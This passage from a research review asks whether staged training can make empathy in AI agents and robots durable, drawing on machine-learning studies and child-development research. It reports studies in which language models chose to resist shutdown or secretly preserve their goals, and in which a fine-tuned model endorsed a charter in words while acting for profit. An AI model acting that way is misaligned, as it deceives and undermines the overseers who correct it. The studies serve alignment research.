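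To remedy this, they made the stages less separate by replacing about 30 per cent of the updates in both halves of training with updates on a small sample of the English text from the second half. In models with a billion parameters, this improved performance on English and on the early and late material combined. If empathy works the same way, a robot that will later live among strangers should meet a few of them from the start, even if most of its early lessons involve one caregiver.

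### When order hardly matters

Psychologists debated this long before large language models. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network failed to learn an artificial language with complex sentences when trained on the whole language at once, but succeeded when it began with simple sentences or with a short memory that gradually lengthened. He called this "the importance of starting small." Douglas Rohde and David Plaut replied in 1999 that similar networks learned such languages well from the full range of sentences, and that starting small could even impair their learning.

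Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with more than 25,000 image networks. They ranked pictures by difficulty, started each network on a fraction of them and gradually added the rest, in easy-first, hard-first or random order. They tried 180 schedules for adding pictures in each order. With ordinary training time and clean labels, no order significantly beat normal training on all the pictures at once.

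Easy-first training did help when time was short or many labels were wrong. On one set of pictures, it helped networks that trained for 1,760 steps or fewer, compared with 35,200 in standard training. This fits the idea that a curriculum mainly speeds up learning. A robot with only a week to learn its job might benefit from a curriculum, but learning faster would not make its concern for people last longer.

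Wu and colleagues also found that networks trained without a curriculum tended to learn pictures in a similar order. A robot might similarly learn to recognise loud crying before quiet pain, whatever order its designers taught them in.

The language models studied so far gain no special advantage from learning in the order children do. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, among models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, those trained on text arranged by the age at which people acquire words showed no consistent advantage over those trained on text in random order. Putting text with more varied verbs first raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average. The smallest models gained the most from this order, and the largest did not benefit.

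*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) analyses an idealised learning problem in which training on easier material first leads to a better final result as well as faster learning, although the advantage disappears when the task becomes too hard. Order can matter, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that learners do better when they start with simple things.

In staged training, the last stage sometimes has the most influence. *OrthAlign* (2025) reports training a language model to be harmless and then helpful, and also in the reverse order. The average scores were similar, at 79.6 and 77.3 respectively, but the model scored higher on whichever quality it was trained for last: 92.7 against 88.1 for harmlessness, and 71.1 against 61.9 for helpfulness.

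### Teaching values during pretraining

Language models provide a more direct test, because developers can teach them values at different times. Most of their training is pretraining, in which they learn to predict an enormous collection of text. Developers then usually fine-tune them on conversations and other examples of good behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cite earlier findings that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour added afterwards. But pretraining also involves far more text, so the difference may come from the amount of training rather than its timing.

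Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to change what models learn about AI before fine-tuning begins. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and, for one of them, added documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, which made up about 1 per cent of its training text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as resisting shutdown or secretly preserving its own goals. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9 per cent of the time.

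Most of this difference remained after both models received the same fine-tuning. When they were instructed only that they were AI assistants, the two models chose the misaligned action 41 and 12 per cent of the time, a gap of 29 percentage points, compared with 36 before fine-tuning. Without that instruction, the gap was 22 points.

The documents also worked when added late, though. When the researchers added them only in the last 1 per cent of the training before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time without the instruction, compared with 13.2 per cent when they added them throughout. The late version used less than a tenth as much of the new text.

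Models trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 27 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model. Models trained on these documents only at the end of pretraining still chose it about 46 per cent of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. If early training had an especially lasting effect on these models, the early documents should have done the most lasting harm.

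Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, used multiple-choice questions and did no reinforcement learning. Their fine-tuning dealt mostly with other dangers, such as users who ask for harmful information, so what the models learned early persisted through later training that hardly contradicted it.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives staging more support. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and varied when they introduced safety material, which included harmful text rewritten with explanations of the danger and examples of refusing harmful requests. They introduced it at the beginning of pretraining, or after 20 or 60 per cent, and used only safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the models that received it after 20 or 60 per cent were usually the safest. After further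 fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing it at about 20 per cent worked best.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. A similar argument supports teaching a robot to read faces before it meets a crying stranger. But when text was generated with a method that drops continuations the model itself predicts are harmful, introducing safety material from the start of training worked best. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total, so the study can't isolate the effect of timing. Timing probably had some effect, though, because more material did not consistently make models safer.

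### What happens when later training disagrees

A more demanding test is to train a model in one motive and then give it a reason to act on another. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented trading world where the model assigned crews to trade routes. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

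Next, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and less often when doing so cost more. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A household robot with the same problem would speak warmly of helping people but put finishing the floors by six ahead of helping them.

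This is less dramatic than the number 164 makes it look, because the other 8,028 fine-tuning examples gave the model no information about which motive to follow. But an agent's later life may be similar. Kindness and self-interest lead to the same action on most days, so the agent learns which one others will reward from the few days when they conflict.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence, even without examples that favoured profit. In another model, after ordinary fine-tuning, the early training increased charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. When the model could reason in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable option. Baines and colleagues caution that leading AI companies may use better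 methods than theirs.

Early training on values can therefore survive a lot of later training on other subjects, but it can lose most of its influence after a little training that contradicts it. To be robust, a robot's empathy has to survive contradictory training.

### Whether a long life washes out a childhood

Byrnes's argument in the previous section, that a long life in the real world outweighs a designed childhood, assumes that an AI keeps learning after that childhood ends. Dohare and colleagues show that artificial agents can lose the ability to learn. Later experience can't properly reshape an agent that has lost this ability, though the ant's collapse suggests that the agent may lose the effects of its childhood too. If engineers use something like continual backpropagation to keep an AI learning, later experience is more likely to erase those effects, as Byrnes describes.

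As Dohare and colleagues note, developers usually stop updating a language model before they release it. The effects of its training then last because no later training can change them, and Byrnes's argument applies only to the stages before release. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that the last of those stages can matter most when it conflicts with the others. A household robot that stopped learning before release could not get to know its owner. Whether engineers should freeze only its values is a separate question.

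Byrnes made exceptions for AIs that do something irreversible, or rewrite their own code, soon after they leave home. In the previous section's example, fifty acts of comforting almost closed the gap between two robots from different homes. But if each robot has to decide in its first week whether to move its owner into a care home and sell her house, the difference due to their upbringings will still be almost as large as on the day they left. The robots may later agree about what they should have done, but a robot that sold the house can't undo the sale.

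Both exceptions depend on how much the AI can do before it has learned much from the world. Childhood therefore matters least for a household robot that will run ordinary errands for years, and most for a powerful AI that can act on a large scale as soon as its designers release it.

### A fair test of staging

Researchers could test the effect of staging on empathy with something like Yoshida and Man's simulated field, where agents gather food and can carry it to a stranded partner. The agents would get four kinds of lesson: keeping up their own energy, telling from a partner's appearance when it is hungry, handing over food at close range, and carrying food across the field to a partner that can't move. Half the agents would take the lessons in that order, and the other half would get them shuffled together. Within each half, some agents would have the empathy reward and the others would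 be rewarded only for meeting their own needs. Every agent would spend the same number of steps on each lesson.

Agents trained for the same number of steps can still have different experiences, because what an agent sees depends on what it does. To separate the effect of those experiences from the effect of their order, researchers could adapt Nikishin and colleagues' experiment with the fresh copy and train a new agent on a staged agent's stored experience in shuffled order. If the new agent became just as helpful, the staged agent would have benefited from collecting better experience, not from the order in which its network learned from it.

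After training, the agents would keep learning while the researchers changed their circumstances. To test generality, the researchers would first introduce partners that show hunger in unfamiliar ways. To test robustness, they would then make keeping food more rewarding or remove the empathy reward.

The researchers would have to measure how quickly helping declines as well as how long it lasts. Suppose two agents start this phase with values of 0.9 and 0.6 for helping, which no longer brings any reward, and each stops once its value falls below 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, each unrewarded act removes a tenth of the remaining value, so the first agent stops after 11 acts and the second after 7. The first agent's concern fades at the same rate as the second's and lasts longer only because it started out stronger. Engineers might have achieved the same thing with a larger reward.

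The three positions make different predictions about the results.

| Position | With the empathy reward | Without the empathy reward | When partners and incentives change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed empathy reward | Staged and shuffled agents end up about equally helpful | Neither group keeps helping at a cost to itself | The two rewarded groups change at about the same rate |
| Staging | Staged agents may be only slightly more helpful at first | On the strongest version, staged agents still help | Staged agents help more kinds of partner, and their helping declines more slowly |
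| Innate drives and experience | Order makes little difference if the agents live long enough | Neither group keeps helping at a cost to itself | Any gap between staged and shuffled agents shrinks as they go on learning |

Supporters of a fixed reward and supporters of innate drives expect nearly the same results, because an empathy reward is something like an innate drive, so the test would mainly show whether staging adds anything. Even a result in favour of staging would not rule out the innate-drives view, since human drives might include a timetable that the simple reward leaves out.

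None of the studies described so far comes close to running the full test. Yoshida and Man compared agents with and without the reward but didn't stage their training. Tice and colleagues moved similar material to different points in training, but they also changed the amount and measured answers to questions instead of help that requires the helper to give something up. Baines and colleagues changed the incentives but not the order.

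In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then rewarded them for producing the kinds of sentences that draw particular responses from caregivers. Rewarding sentences whose structure caregivers tend to reuse made the models' speech more grammatical, while rewarding sentences that tend to get an affectionate response made it slightly less grammatical. The comparison separates the effects of different kinds of feedback, which a test of caregiver scaffolding would also need to do. But the feedback always came after the exposure to speech, so the study can't show whether the order matters, and it measured grammar rather than concern for others.

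The networks in Yoshida and Man's simplest task were tiny, so a first version of the test would take little compute. However, Harwani and Zheng's results suggest that training order may matter most in networks with no spare capacity. Researchers would need to repeat the test with much larger networks before concluding anything about a household robot.

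## What human development shows about early care

Supporters of all three positions cite evidence from children. Those who favour staging point out that empathy seems to develop in a regular order, and that children who lack proper care early in life often have lasting social problems. Those who favour a built-in reward or innate drives reply that babies show signs of concern very early, and that differences in empathy are partly genetic.

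Evidence about children is hard to apply to machines. Children have innate drives that a robot may lack, and researchers can't remove those drives to see what difference they make. Nor can they raise children on the same experiences in a different order, and a child's brain matures as its experience builds up. The evidence is more useful for testing whether a supposed prerequisite for concern is necessary. If babies feel concern before they reach it, then at least one kind of agent can do without it.

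### Hoffman's stages

The psychologist Martin Hoffman set out the most influential account of how empathy develops, beginning in 1975. He argued that a child's empathy changes in kind whenever its understanding of people improves:

1. For roughly the first year, another person's distress makes the baby distressed. It can't tell the other's distress from its own, so it feels no concern for anyone else.
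2. Around the middle of the second year, the child recognises itself in a mirror and understands that it is a separate person. It can now feel concern, but may offer whatever would comfort itself.
3. At two or three, the child begins to understand that others think and feel differently from itself, and can start to offer what they need.

Emotion Researcher's *Empathy and its Development* illustrates the second step with a young child who brings their own toy to an upset adult. Asada's sequence for robots also starts with emotional contagion, and it requires a robot to tell itself from others before it can develop sympathy.

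According to *The development of sympathy from 5 to 7 years*, Hoffman offered no data of his own to test his stage theory, although twin studies have since found that concern increases between 14 and 36 months. This increase is weak support, because concern could also grow steadily without stages. The theory also predicts that babies show distress but no concern in their first year, which would be easier to disprove.

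### Concern in the first year

In *Concern for Others in the First Year of Life* (2013), Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues rejected this prediction. They argued that to feel concern, a baby needs only a basic sense that someone else is the one crying, not the ability to reflect on itself. Newborns seem to have this sense, since they don't cry at recordings of their own crying. Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler had already found modest concern before the first birthday in a study of only 37 infants, *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011).

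In *Caring babies*, Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020) followed a larger group, visiting 165 Israeli infants at three months and returning at six, 12 and 18 months. The last visit included 147 of them. At each visit, the mother pretended to hurt her finger with a toy, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and the baby watched a video of another infant crying. For comparison, the baby watched its mother read aloud from a science textbook and saw a video of an infant babbling. Coders scored three reactions from 0 to 3: concern (such as a sad or sober face turned toward the victim), attempts to find out what was wrong, and the baby's own distress.

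The results were close to the opposite of Hoffman's prediction. Both three-month-olds and six-month-olds showed more concern when someone was in distress than during the calm scenes. Their own distress during the distress scenes averaged about 0.2, no higher than in the calm scenes. Knowing what the babies were watching might have biased the coders, so another coder rated silent videos of six-month-olds without knowing which scenes they were watching, and still saw much more concern in the distress scenes.

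Helping developed much later than concern. No baby helped at three or six months, but 14 per cent did at 12 months and 41 per cent at 18 months. Babies who showed more concern at six months were more likely to help a year later.

Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, suspected that the babies were reacting to a surprising, emotional event rather than to suffering. They used the same scoring scheme with 127 infants but replaced the calm scene with an experimenter laughing for a minute. They observed all the infants at six months, about half at 10 months, the other half at 14 months, and 97 of the infants at 18 months.

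| Age | Davidov and colleagues: distress | Davidov and colleagues: calm | Paulus and colleagues: crying | Paulus and colleagues: laughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.64 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 10 months | – | – | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 12 months | 1.10 | – | – | – |
| 14 months | – | – | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 18 months | 1.29 | – | 1.22 | 0.07 |

The table gives average concern scores. The scores from Paulus and colleagues are for the experimenter only, and those after six months come from adding up the changes they estimated.

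Even at six months, babies showed more concern for a crying person than for a laughing one. Paulus and colleagues consider this difference too faint to count as real concern, because a furrowed brow can also mean surprise. They add that six-month-olds who scored higher on concern also tended to be more distressed themselves. They also report that before 18 months, babies who showed concern for their mothers were no more likely than others to show it for the experimenter. Davidov and colleagues found neither pattern. In their sample, concern was already consistent across different victims at three months.

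Both teams used the same scale, but six-month-olds who saw a hurt experimenter scored an average of 1.13 in one study and 0.32 in the other. By 18 months, the averages were 1.33 and 1.22. The results therefore differ most at the age when the signs are faintest. Differences in how the experimenters acted hurt or how the teams coded the infants' responses may explain part of the gap.

Neither study gives much support to the idea that children must recognize themselves in a mirror before they show concern for others. Paulus and colleagues had mothers secretly put a red dot on their 18-month-olds' noses and watched whether the children touched their noses when they saw their reflections. Children who did showed no more concern for the experimenter than children who didn't. They showed slightly more for their mothers, but only by a statistical test that looked for a link in one direction. Paulus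 and colleagues side with Hoffman on when concern appears, but they describe its growth as gradual.

This matters for staging because the argument from order assumed that sympathy has to develop out of a simpler ability to match others' feelings. If babies have both concern and contagion from the start, as Davidov and colleagues believe, then humans are a counterexample. If Paulus and colleagues are right, concern may develop out of contagion after all. *Developing kind emotions in caring environments* (Speidel, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2026) still treats the timing as unsettled. Davidov's and Paulus's teams agree that helping comes late, but a baby with a fixed drive would also help late, because it would first have to learn how to move around and what helps.

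Concern may also become narrower as children grow. In research cited in *The development of sympathy from 5 to 7 years*, girls' concern for their mothers increased between 16 and 22 months, while their concern for a stranger decreased. Children aged four to eight were more willing to help a child they knew, or a child who was not to blame for the trouble, and these factors mattered more to the older children. A robot that developed like a child might therefore become better at helping but also more selective about whom it helps.

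### What twin studies measure

Some babies show more concern than others from early on, and researchers use twins to find out why. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. Let A be the share of the variation between children that comes from genes, C the share from the shared environment (whatever makes children in one home alike), and E the rest, which includes experiences the twins don't share and errors of measurement. The correlations between twins should then be:

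r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Subtracting the second from the first gives half of A, so A is twice the difference between the two correlations.

In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents' ratings of their children's empathy had a correlation of 0.75 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. By a simple formula, genes account for 66 per cent of the variation, the shared environment for 9 per cent and everything else for 25 per cent. A full statistical model gave 59, 15 and 27 per cent, but the shared environment's share could have been anywhere from 0 to 41 per cent. An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge*, put the genetic share of empathy at 35 per cent, the shared environment close to zero and the rest at 63 per cent.

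These figures combine affective and cognitive empathy, which may have different origins. In a study of cognitive empathy, *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019) tested how well 344 seven-year-old twins recognised emotions in faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal ones, which suggests that the shared environment mattered and genes contributed nothing. But the paper on the dopamine receptor mentions a study in which ten-year-olds' recognition of facial expressions was substantially heritable.

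The largest body of twin research related to affective empathy concerns callous-unemotional traits, which include low guilt and little concern for others. A review cited in *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* attributed 42 to 68 per cent of the variation in these traits to genes. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous-unemotional traits*, analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 twin pairs between the ages of seven and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5 per cent of the variation in the children's starting levels, but 43.6 per cent of the variation in how those levels changed. These figures can't be used as estimates of the genetic share for affective empathy itself, because callousness is not simply the reverse of affective empathy and mothers' ratings are not the same as observed behaviour.

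Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues observed both kinds of empathy directly in younger children in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*. They studied 409 pairs of twins, who saw their mothers and an examiner pretend to be in pain. According to Davidov and colleagues' summary, genes helped to explain the differences between children only from the age of 24 months. An innate tendency could take this long to appear, or weak measurement could hide it at younger ages.

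### Why ordinary homes can mislead

Twin studies estimate what makes children differ in empathy, so they cannot detect the effect of care that nearly every child receives. Their low estimates for the shared environment therefore do not show that parents have little effect on how empathic their children become.

Suppose a child's concern for others ranges from 1 to 5 depending on its inherited temperament, provided that someone responds to at least a third of its cries, and is zero otherwise. If every family in a twin study responds to at least half the cries, temperament explains all the variation in concern and the shared environment explains none. A child whose carers respond to only one cry in ten would grow up with no concern for others, but the study would not detect this effect because no such child took part.

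The same reasoning applies to genes. If every human has an identical drive that makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, that drive contributes nothing to heritability. Heritability, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence for or against the compact-value-generator hypothesis.

Twin studies can also miss the effects of parenting within ordinary homes, because parents don't treat two children alike. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* reports that when parents treated identical twins differently, the twins also differed in callousness. These twins shared their genes and home, so the standard calculation would put this difference under E. The link between parental warmth and callousness was weaker in adolescence than in childhood in the same sample. Parents may have been colder to the twin who was already more callous.

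### Children who began life in institutions

Researchers have followed children from Romanian orphanages to learn what happens without ordinary care. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how it began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, aged 22 months on average. The researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families they had trained and which would stay. They also recruited 72 children of the same age who lived with their own families.

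Because the children were assigned by draw, differences between the two institutional groups are unlikely to reflect which children seemed most appealing to foster parents. But the trial probably understates the effect of institutional care. Many children in the group that stayed in institutions left later, and the researchers did not prevent this. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about the age of 12, children in the trial had spent anywhere from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in institutions. The foster children had also spent their first months or years in an institution, so the trial compares a move to foster care with no planned move, rather than good care from birth with none.

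The project's closest measure of empathy was a questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits, which carers filled in when the children were 12. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, by Humphreys and colleagues, reports no significant difference between the two groups' scores overall. However, children assigned to stay in institutions were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off. Foster care may have mainly prevented extreme cases, but the result needs repeating because it appeared with only one of the two ways of scoring. The effect was stronger in boys. Among them, part of it seemed to come from how carers had responded to the child's distress at 42 months, but the carers' warmth did not explain it.

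The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom English families adopted after they had spent between one and 43 months in Romanian institutions, and 52 adoptees from the United Kingdom who had never lived in an institution. The study did not assign children at random, but those from Romania moved to far better homes. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that nearly all the additional risk of later difficulties was in children who had spent more than six months in an institution. Of these 101 children, 26 developed quasi-autism, a set of autistic features that followed deprivation. Many researchers also regard disinhibited social engagement, in which a child is unusually willing to approach or go off with strangers, as a specific result of early deprivation. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact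 of negative life events* includes both among the problems that the study traced into adulthood.

These are serious social difficulties, but neither measures empathy. A child who goes off with a stranger may still comfort a friend, and an autistic child may care about someone's pain but have trouble recognizing it. The outcomes also varied widely, since about three-quarters of the children with long deprivation did not develop quasi-autism.

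The step at six months looks like a critical period, because years in a good home did not remove the difference, but it could also reflect how long the children were deprived. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* notes that most of them had entered the institutions in their first weeks. A child adopted at 20 months had therefore both started family life later and been deprived for longer than one adopted at four months. Achille and colleagues could test timing and duration separately in their networks, but nobody could do that to children. The Bucharest project doesn't separate them either, because the draw decided who went to a foster family but not each child's age at placement.

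Lasting harm counts against the simplest prediction from innate drives, which is that a child who missed ordinary experience would catch up once it had enough. The harm fits a generator with its own timetable, but it also fits general damage to the brain, because children deprived in infancy missed conversation and play as well as comfort.

### Adoptive parents and inherited risk

When children are adopted soon after birth, the parents who raise them are not the ones who supplied their genes. Hyde and colleagues used this separation to study callous-unemotional behaviour in 561 adopted children. According to *Parental positive regard and expressed emotion*, they observed adoptive mothers with their children at 18 months and followed the children until 27 months. Antisocial behaviour in the biological mother predicted more callousness in the child. But callousness decreased more, and inherited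 risk had less effect, in children whose adoptive mothers used more positive reinforcement, such as praise. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that high levels of positive reinforcement offset the inherited risk completely.

*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* summarises a companion study of the same children that suggests one way the risk is passed on. Relatively fearless biological mothers had children who were more fearless at 18 months and more callous at 27 months. Very positive adoptive parenting weakened this path too. A fearless toddler may learn little from scolding because it isn't afraid of the consequences, but it can still enjoy praise.

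The twin method can also hide this kind of protection. Suppose some children inherit a risk of callousness that matters only if their parents are cold. Identical twins raised in a cold home turn out alike, because they either both have the risk or both lack it. But sometimes only one fraternal twin has it, and only that twin becomes callous. The formula would count that difference as genetic, even though warmer parents would have prevented it.

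Studying adoptive families doesn't establish what the parents' behaviour caused, because nobody assigned the mothers to praise their children more, and an affectionate toddler probably gets more praise than a callous one. *Parenting and Peer Victimization in the Development of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* cites research on adoptive families in which harsh parenting and callous behaviour each predicted increases in the other from age two and a half to four and a half. The nine-month follow-up is also too short to show that the protection lasts.

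### Necessary input, moderator or source

Early care could contribute to empathy in three ways. It could be necessary for innate tendencies to develop. It could strengthen or weaken inherited differences. Or it could create concern for others in a child who had no innate tendency toward it.

Of these, the evidence that care moderates inherited risk is the most direct, because the adoption studies measured inherited risk and parenting separately. But it comes mostly from one group of children, and callousness measured at 27 months is weak evidence of how they will behave as adults. In ordinary families, Paulus and colleagues found that concern grew less between 14 and 18 months in babies who were easily upset and had sensitive mothers, although the researchers had expected such mothers to help these babies most.

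The orphanage studies support the idea that healthy social development in general requires early care, but they support it only weakly for empathy. Overall callousness scores in Bucharest didn't differ significantly between groups, so there is no sign that children without good early care lack concern altogether. The results also don't show how much care is enough. Most families may provide far more than the minimum, and if so, better care would change little.

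The idea that empathic concern comes from care has the least support. In a statement about the study by Paulus and colleagues, LMU's *Developmental psychology* concludes that empathic concern "is not innate, but develops in the context of social interactions". But a trait can be innate and still appear late, as adult teeth do. The main evidence for the mother's influence was that babies with more sensitive mothers showed faster growth in concern for the experimenter between 10 and 14 months. The mother's sensitivity did not predict growth in concern for the experimenter at other ages, or for the mother at any age. The concern that Davidov and colleagues saw at three months doesn't rule out care as the source, though, because those babies had already received three months of care.

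If care in humans works mainly by developing and adjusting innate tendencies, Byrnes is right that an upbringing can't replace them. The Bucharest result on responsiveness suggests a further problem with raising a robot. Whatever boys gained from responsive care came from carers responding to the boys' own distress. A household robot without needs of its own would never be in distress, so even an attentive caregiver would have no distress to respond to.

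## How an agent comes to recognise another's suffering

A robot that is never in distress may also have trouble recognising distress in other people. The difficulty is one of grounding, the link between an internal concept, such as another's pain, and the thing in the world it stands for. Supporters of staging can build an argument on it:

1. An agent cares about someone's suffering only if its reward depends on some internal concept of how that person is faring.
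2. Nobody can write this concept into the agent in advance, so the agent has to learn it.
3. To learn it well, the agent needs a body with states of its own, and dealings with other people.
4. These experiences have to come in order, starting with the agent's own states.

If all four premises are true, designers should raise the agent in stages.

### Whether the reward needs a concept

Some helpful behaviour may not require a concept of welfare. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes mentions an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only when they felt friendly toward them. He notes that the rats may not have needed to understand anyone's feelings. Perhaps happy rats squeak in a certain way, and other rats find that squeak rewarding.

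The robot in the first section works like this, since its reward rises when its microphones pick up less crying. The method fails when people suffer quietly or in another room because, as with Byrnes's example of the unseen spider, a robot rewarded only for what its sensors detect will learn that suffering it can't hear doesn't matter. The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about helping in general, but it is plausible for a robot that has to care about people who hide their pain.

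The second premise is better supported. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suspects that the idea of writing emotion concepts into an AI by hand is incoherent. Engineers could easily list the emotions, but they would also have to specify how each one relates to faces, voices and situations, and he thinks an AI has to learn those relationships.

### Reading a partner by reading oneself

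Yoshida and Man tested whether an agent can learn about others from its own body. The Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward display, five numbers that stood for an emotional expression, whereas in their main experiments it was given the true value. Both agents had the same small neural network, with random connection values that never changed, to turn their energy into a display.

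The Possessor knew its own energy and what its own display looked like. It used these to train a second network, called a self-decoder, to work backwards from display to energy. Training reduced the average of

(decoded energy − actual energy)²

over the Possessor's own experience. The Possessor then applied the self-decoder to the Partner's display and used the result in its reward:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × (decoded partner energy)²

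The reading doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the Partner's energy is −0.6 and the self-decoder reads −0.5. The Partner's need is then 0.36, but the Possessor estimates it as 0.25. If a meal moves the reading to −0.4, the estimate falls to 0.16, so the Possessor still gets a reward for feeding the Partner.

Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times. In both the food-sharing task and the five-position grid world, only coupled agents learned to share. In the grid world, the researchers also compared trained self-decoders with untrained ones, which kept their random starting values. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived once the Possessor had finished learning, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

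| What the Possessor had | Trained self-decoder | Untrained self-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's display, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Decoded energy as an observation, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and sight of the display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and decoded energy as an observation | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

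A Partner that starts with zero energy and never eats will last about 333 steps, because it loses 0.003 per step and the run ends when its energy reaches −1. The uncoupled Possessors therefore did little or nothing for their Partners, even when they had an accurate reading of the Partners' energy.

Training the self-decoder more than doubled survival in agents that had both coupling and information about the Partner. With coupling alone, the two ranges overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. It made no clear difference whether the coupled Possessor observed the raw display or the decoded energy, presumably because its main network could learn to interpret the display by itself.

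In the grid world, coupled agents with untrained self-decoders did far better than uncoupled ones. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and did not see it in the food-sharing task. They suggest it may have happened because energy varies continuously in the grid world, and say more experiments are needed to explain it.

Luck may be part of the explanation. Suppose an untrained self-decoder reads −0.3 when the Partner's energy is −0.5, and −0.1 when it is zero. Both readings are wrong, but feeding a hungry Partner still lowers its estimated need, from 0.09 to 0.01. Another untrained self-decoder might read 0.1 and 0.3 for the same two states. Feeding the Partner would then raise its estimated need from 0.01 to 0.09, so the Possessor would learn to let it starve. A mixture of lucky and unlucky runs would explain the wide ranges for untrained self-decoders. It would also mean that an agent can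 reliably help someone while misreading their state, so engineers can't infer from helpful behaviour alone that a robot recognises suffering.

The experiment supports part of the third premise, since the agents learned to read another's need from their own states. It doesn't show that they had to learn this way. An engineer could have trained the same network on labelled examples of the Partner's displays, but Yoshida and Man did not compare the two methods. Their agents also did not need a caregiver.

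The experiment also doesn't test the fourth premise. The self-decoder learned from data that the Possessor collected while learning how to act, so the agent learned to read its own state, read its Partner's state and share food all at once. This worked, so a separate first stage isn't always necessary. Researchers could test whether a separate stage helps by training some self-decoders fully before the Possessor meets the Partner, training others alongside the policy, and giving both the same amount of experience.

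### When bodies and expressions differ

The self-decoder depends on both agents expressing their energy in exactly the same way. Yoshida and Man justify this by assuming that animals of one species produce spontaneous expressions by similar mechanisms. They did not test a Partner with a different body or different expressions.

Suppose a Partner with an energy of −0.6 produces the display that the Possessor produces at zero. The Possessor will estimate the Partner's need as zero when it is 0.36, and could let the Partner starve. More training won't fix this, because the self-decoder trains only on the Possessor's own displays and energy, so misreading the Partner never counts as an error.

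A household robot would face a harder version of this problem. Its own low battery might make it slow down and flash a light, while the woman on the kitchen floor might grimace, or smile because she is embarrassed. People also differ, so even a robot with a human face and human reactions would misread some of them.

To correct such mistakes, the robot needs information about other people that doesn't come from its own case. It could notice that the woman later asks for a doctor, or hear from her daughter that she always smiles when she is in pain. This need is good evidence for the part of the third premise about dealings with other people, but not for putting those dealings at a particular stage, because the robot could start collecting such corrections on its first day.

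### An innate detector for people

Byrnes proposes a way for people to learn whom to care about without anyone planning their lessons. His sketch, which he revised in May 2026, begins with something like an innate person detector:

1. Circuits in the brainstem respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice, a way of walking or a touch. They set off a brief reaction that turns attention to that person.
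2. A short-term predictor, the same kind of learning circuit as in the spider example, learns what else goes with this reaction, such as a friend's name or the sound of her key in the door.
3. The predictor can then set off the reaction by itself, so merely thinking of the friend is enough.

*Face perception*, by Behrmann and Avidan, reports evidence that humans and many other species turn preferentially toward face-like patterns. This provides some independent support for the first step.

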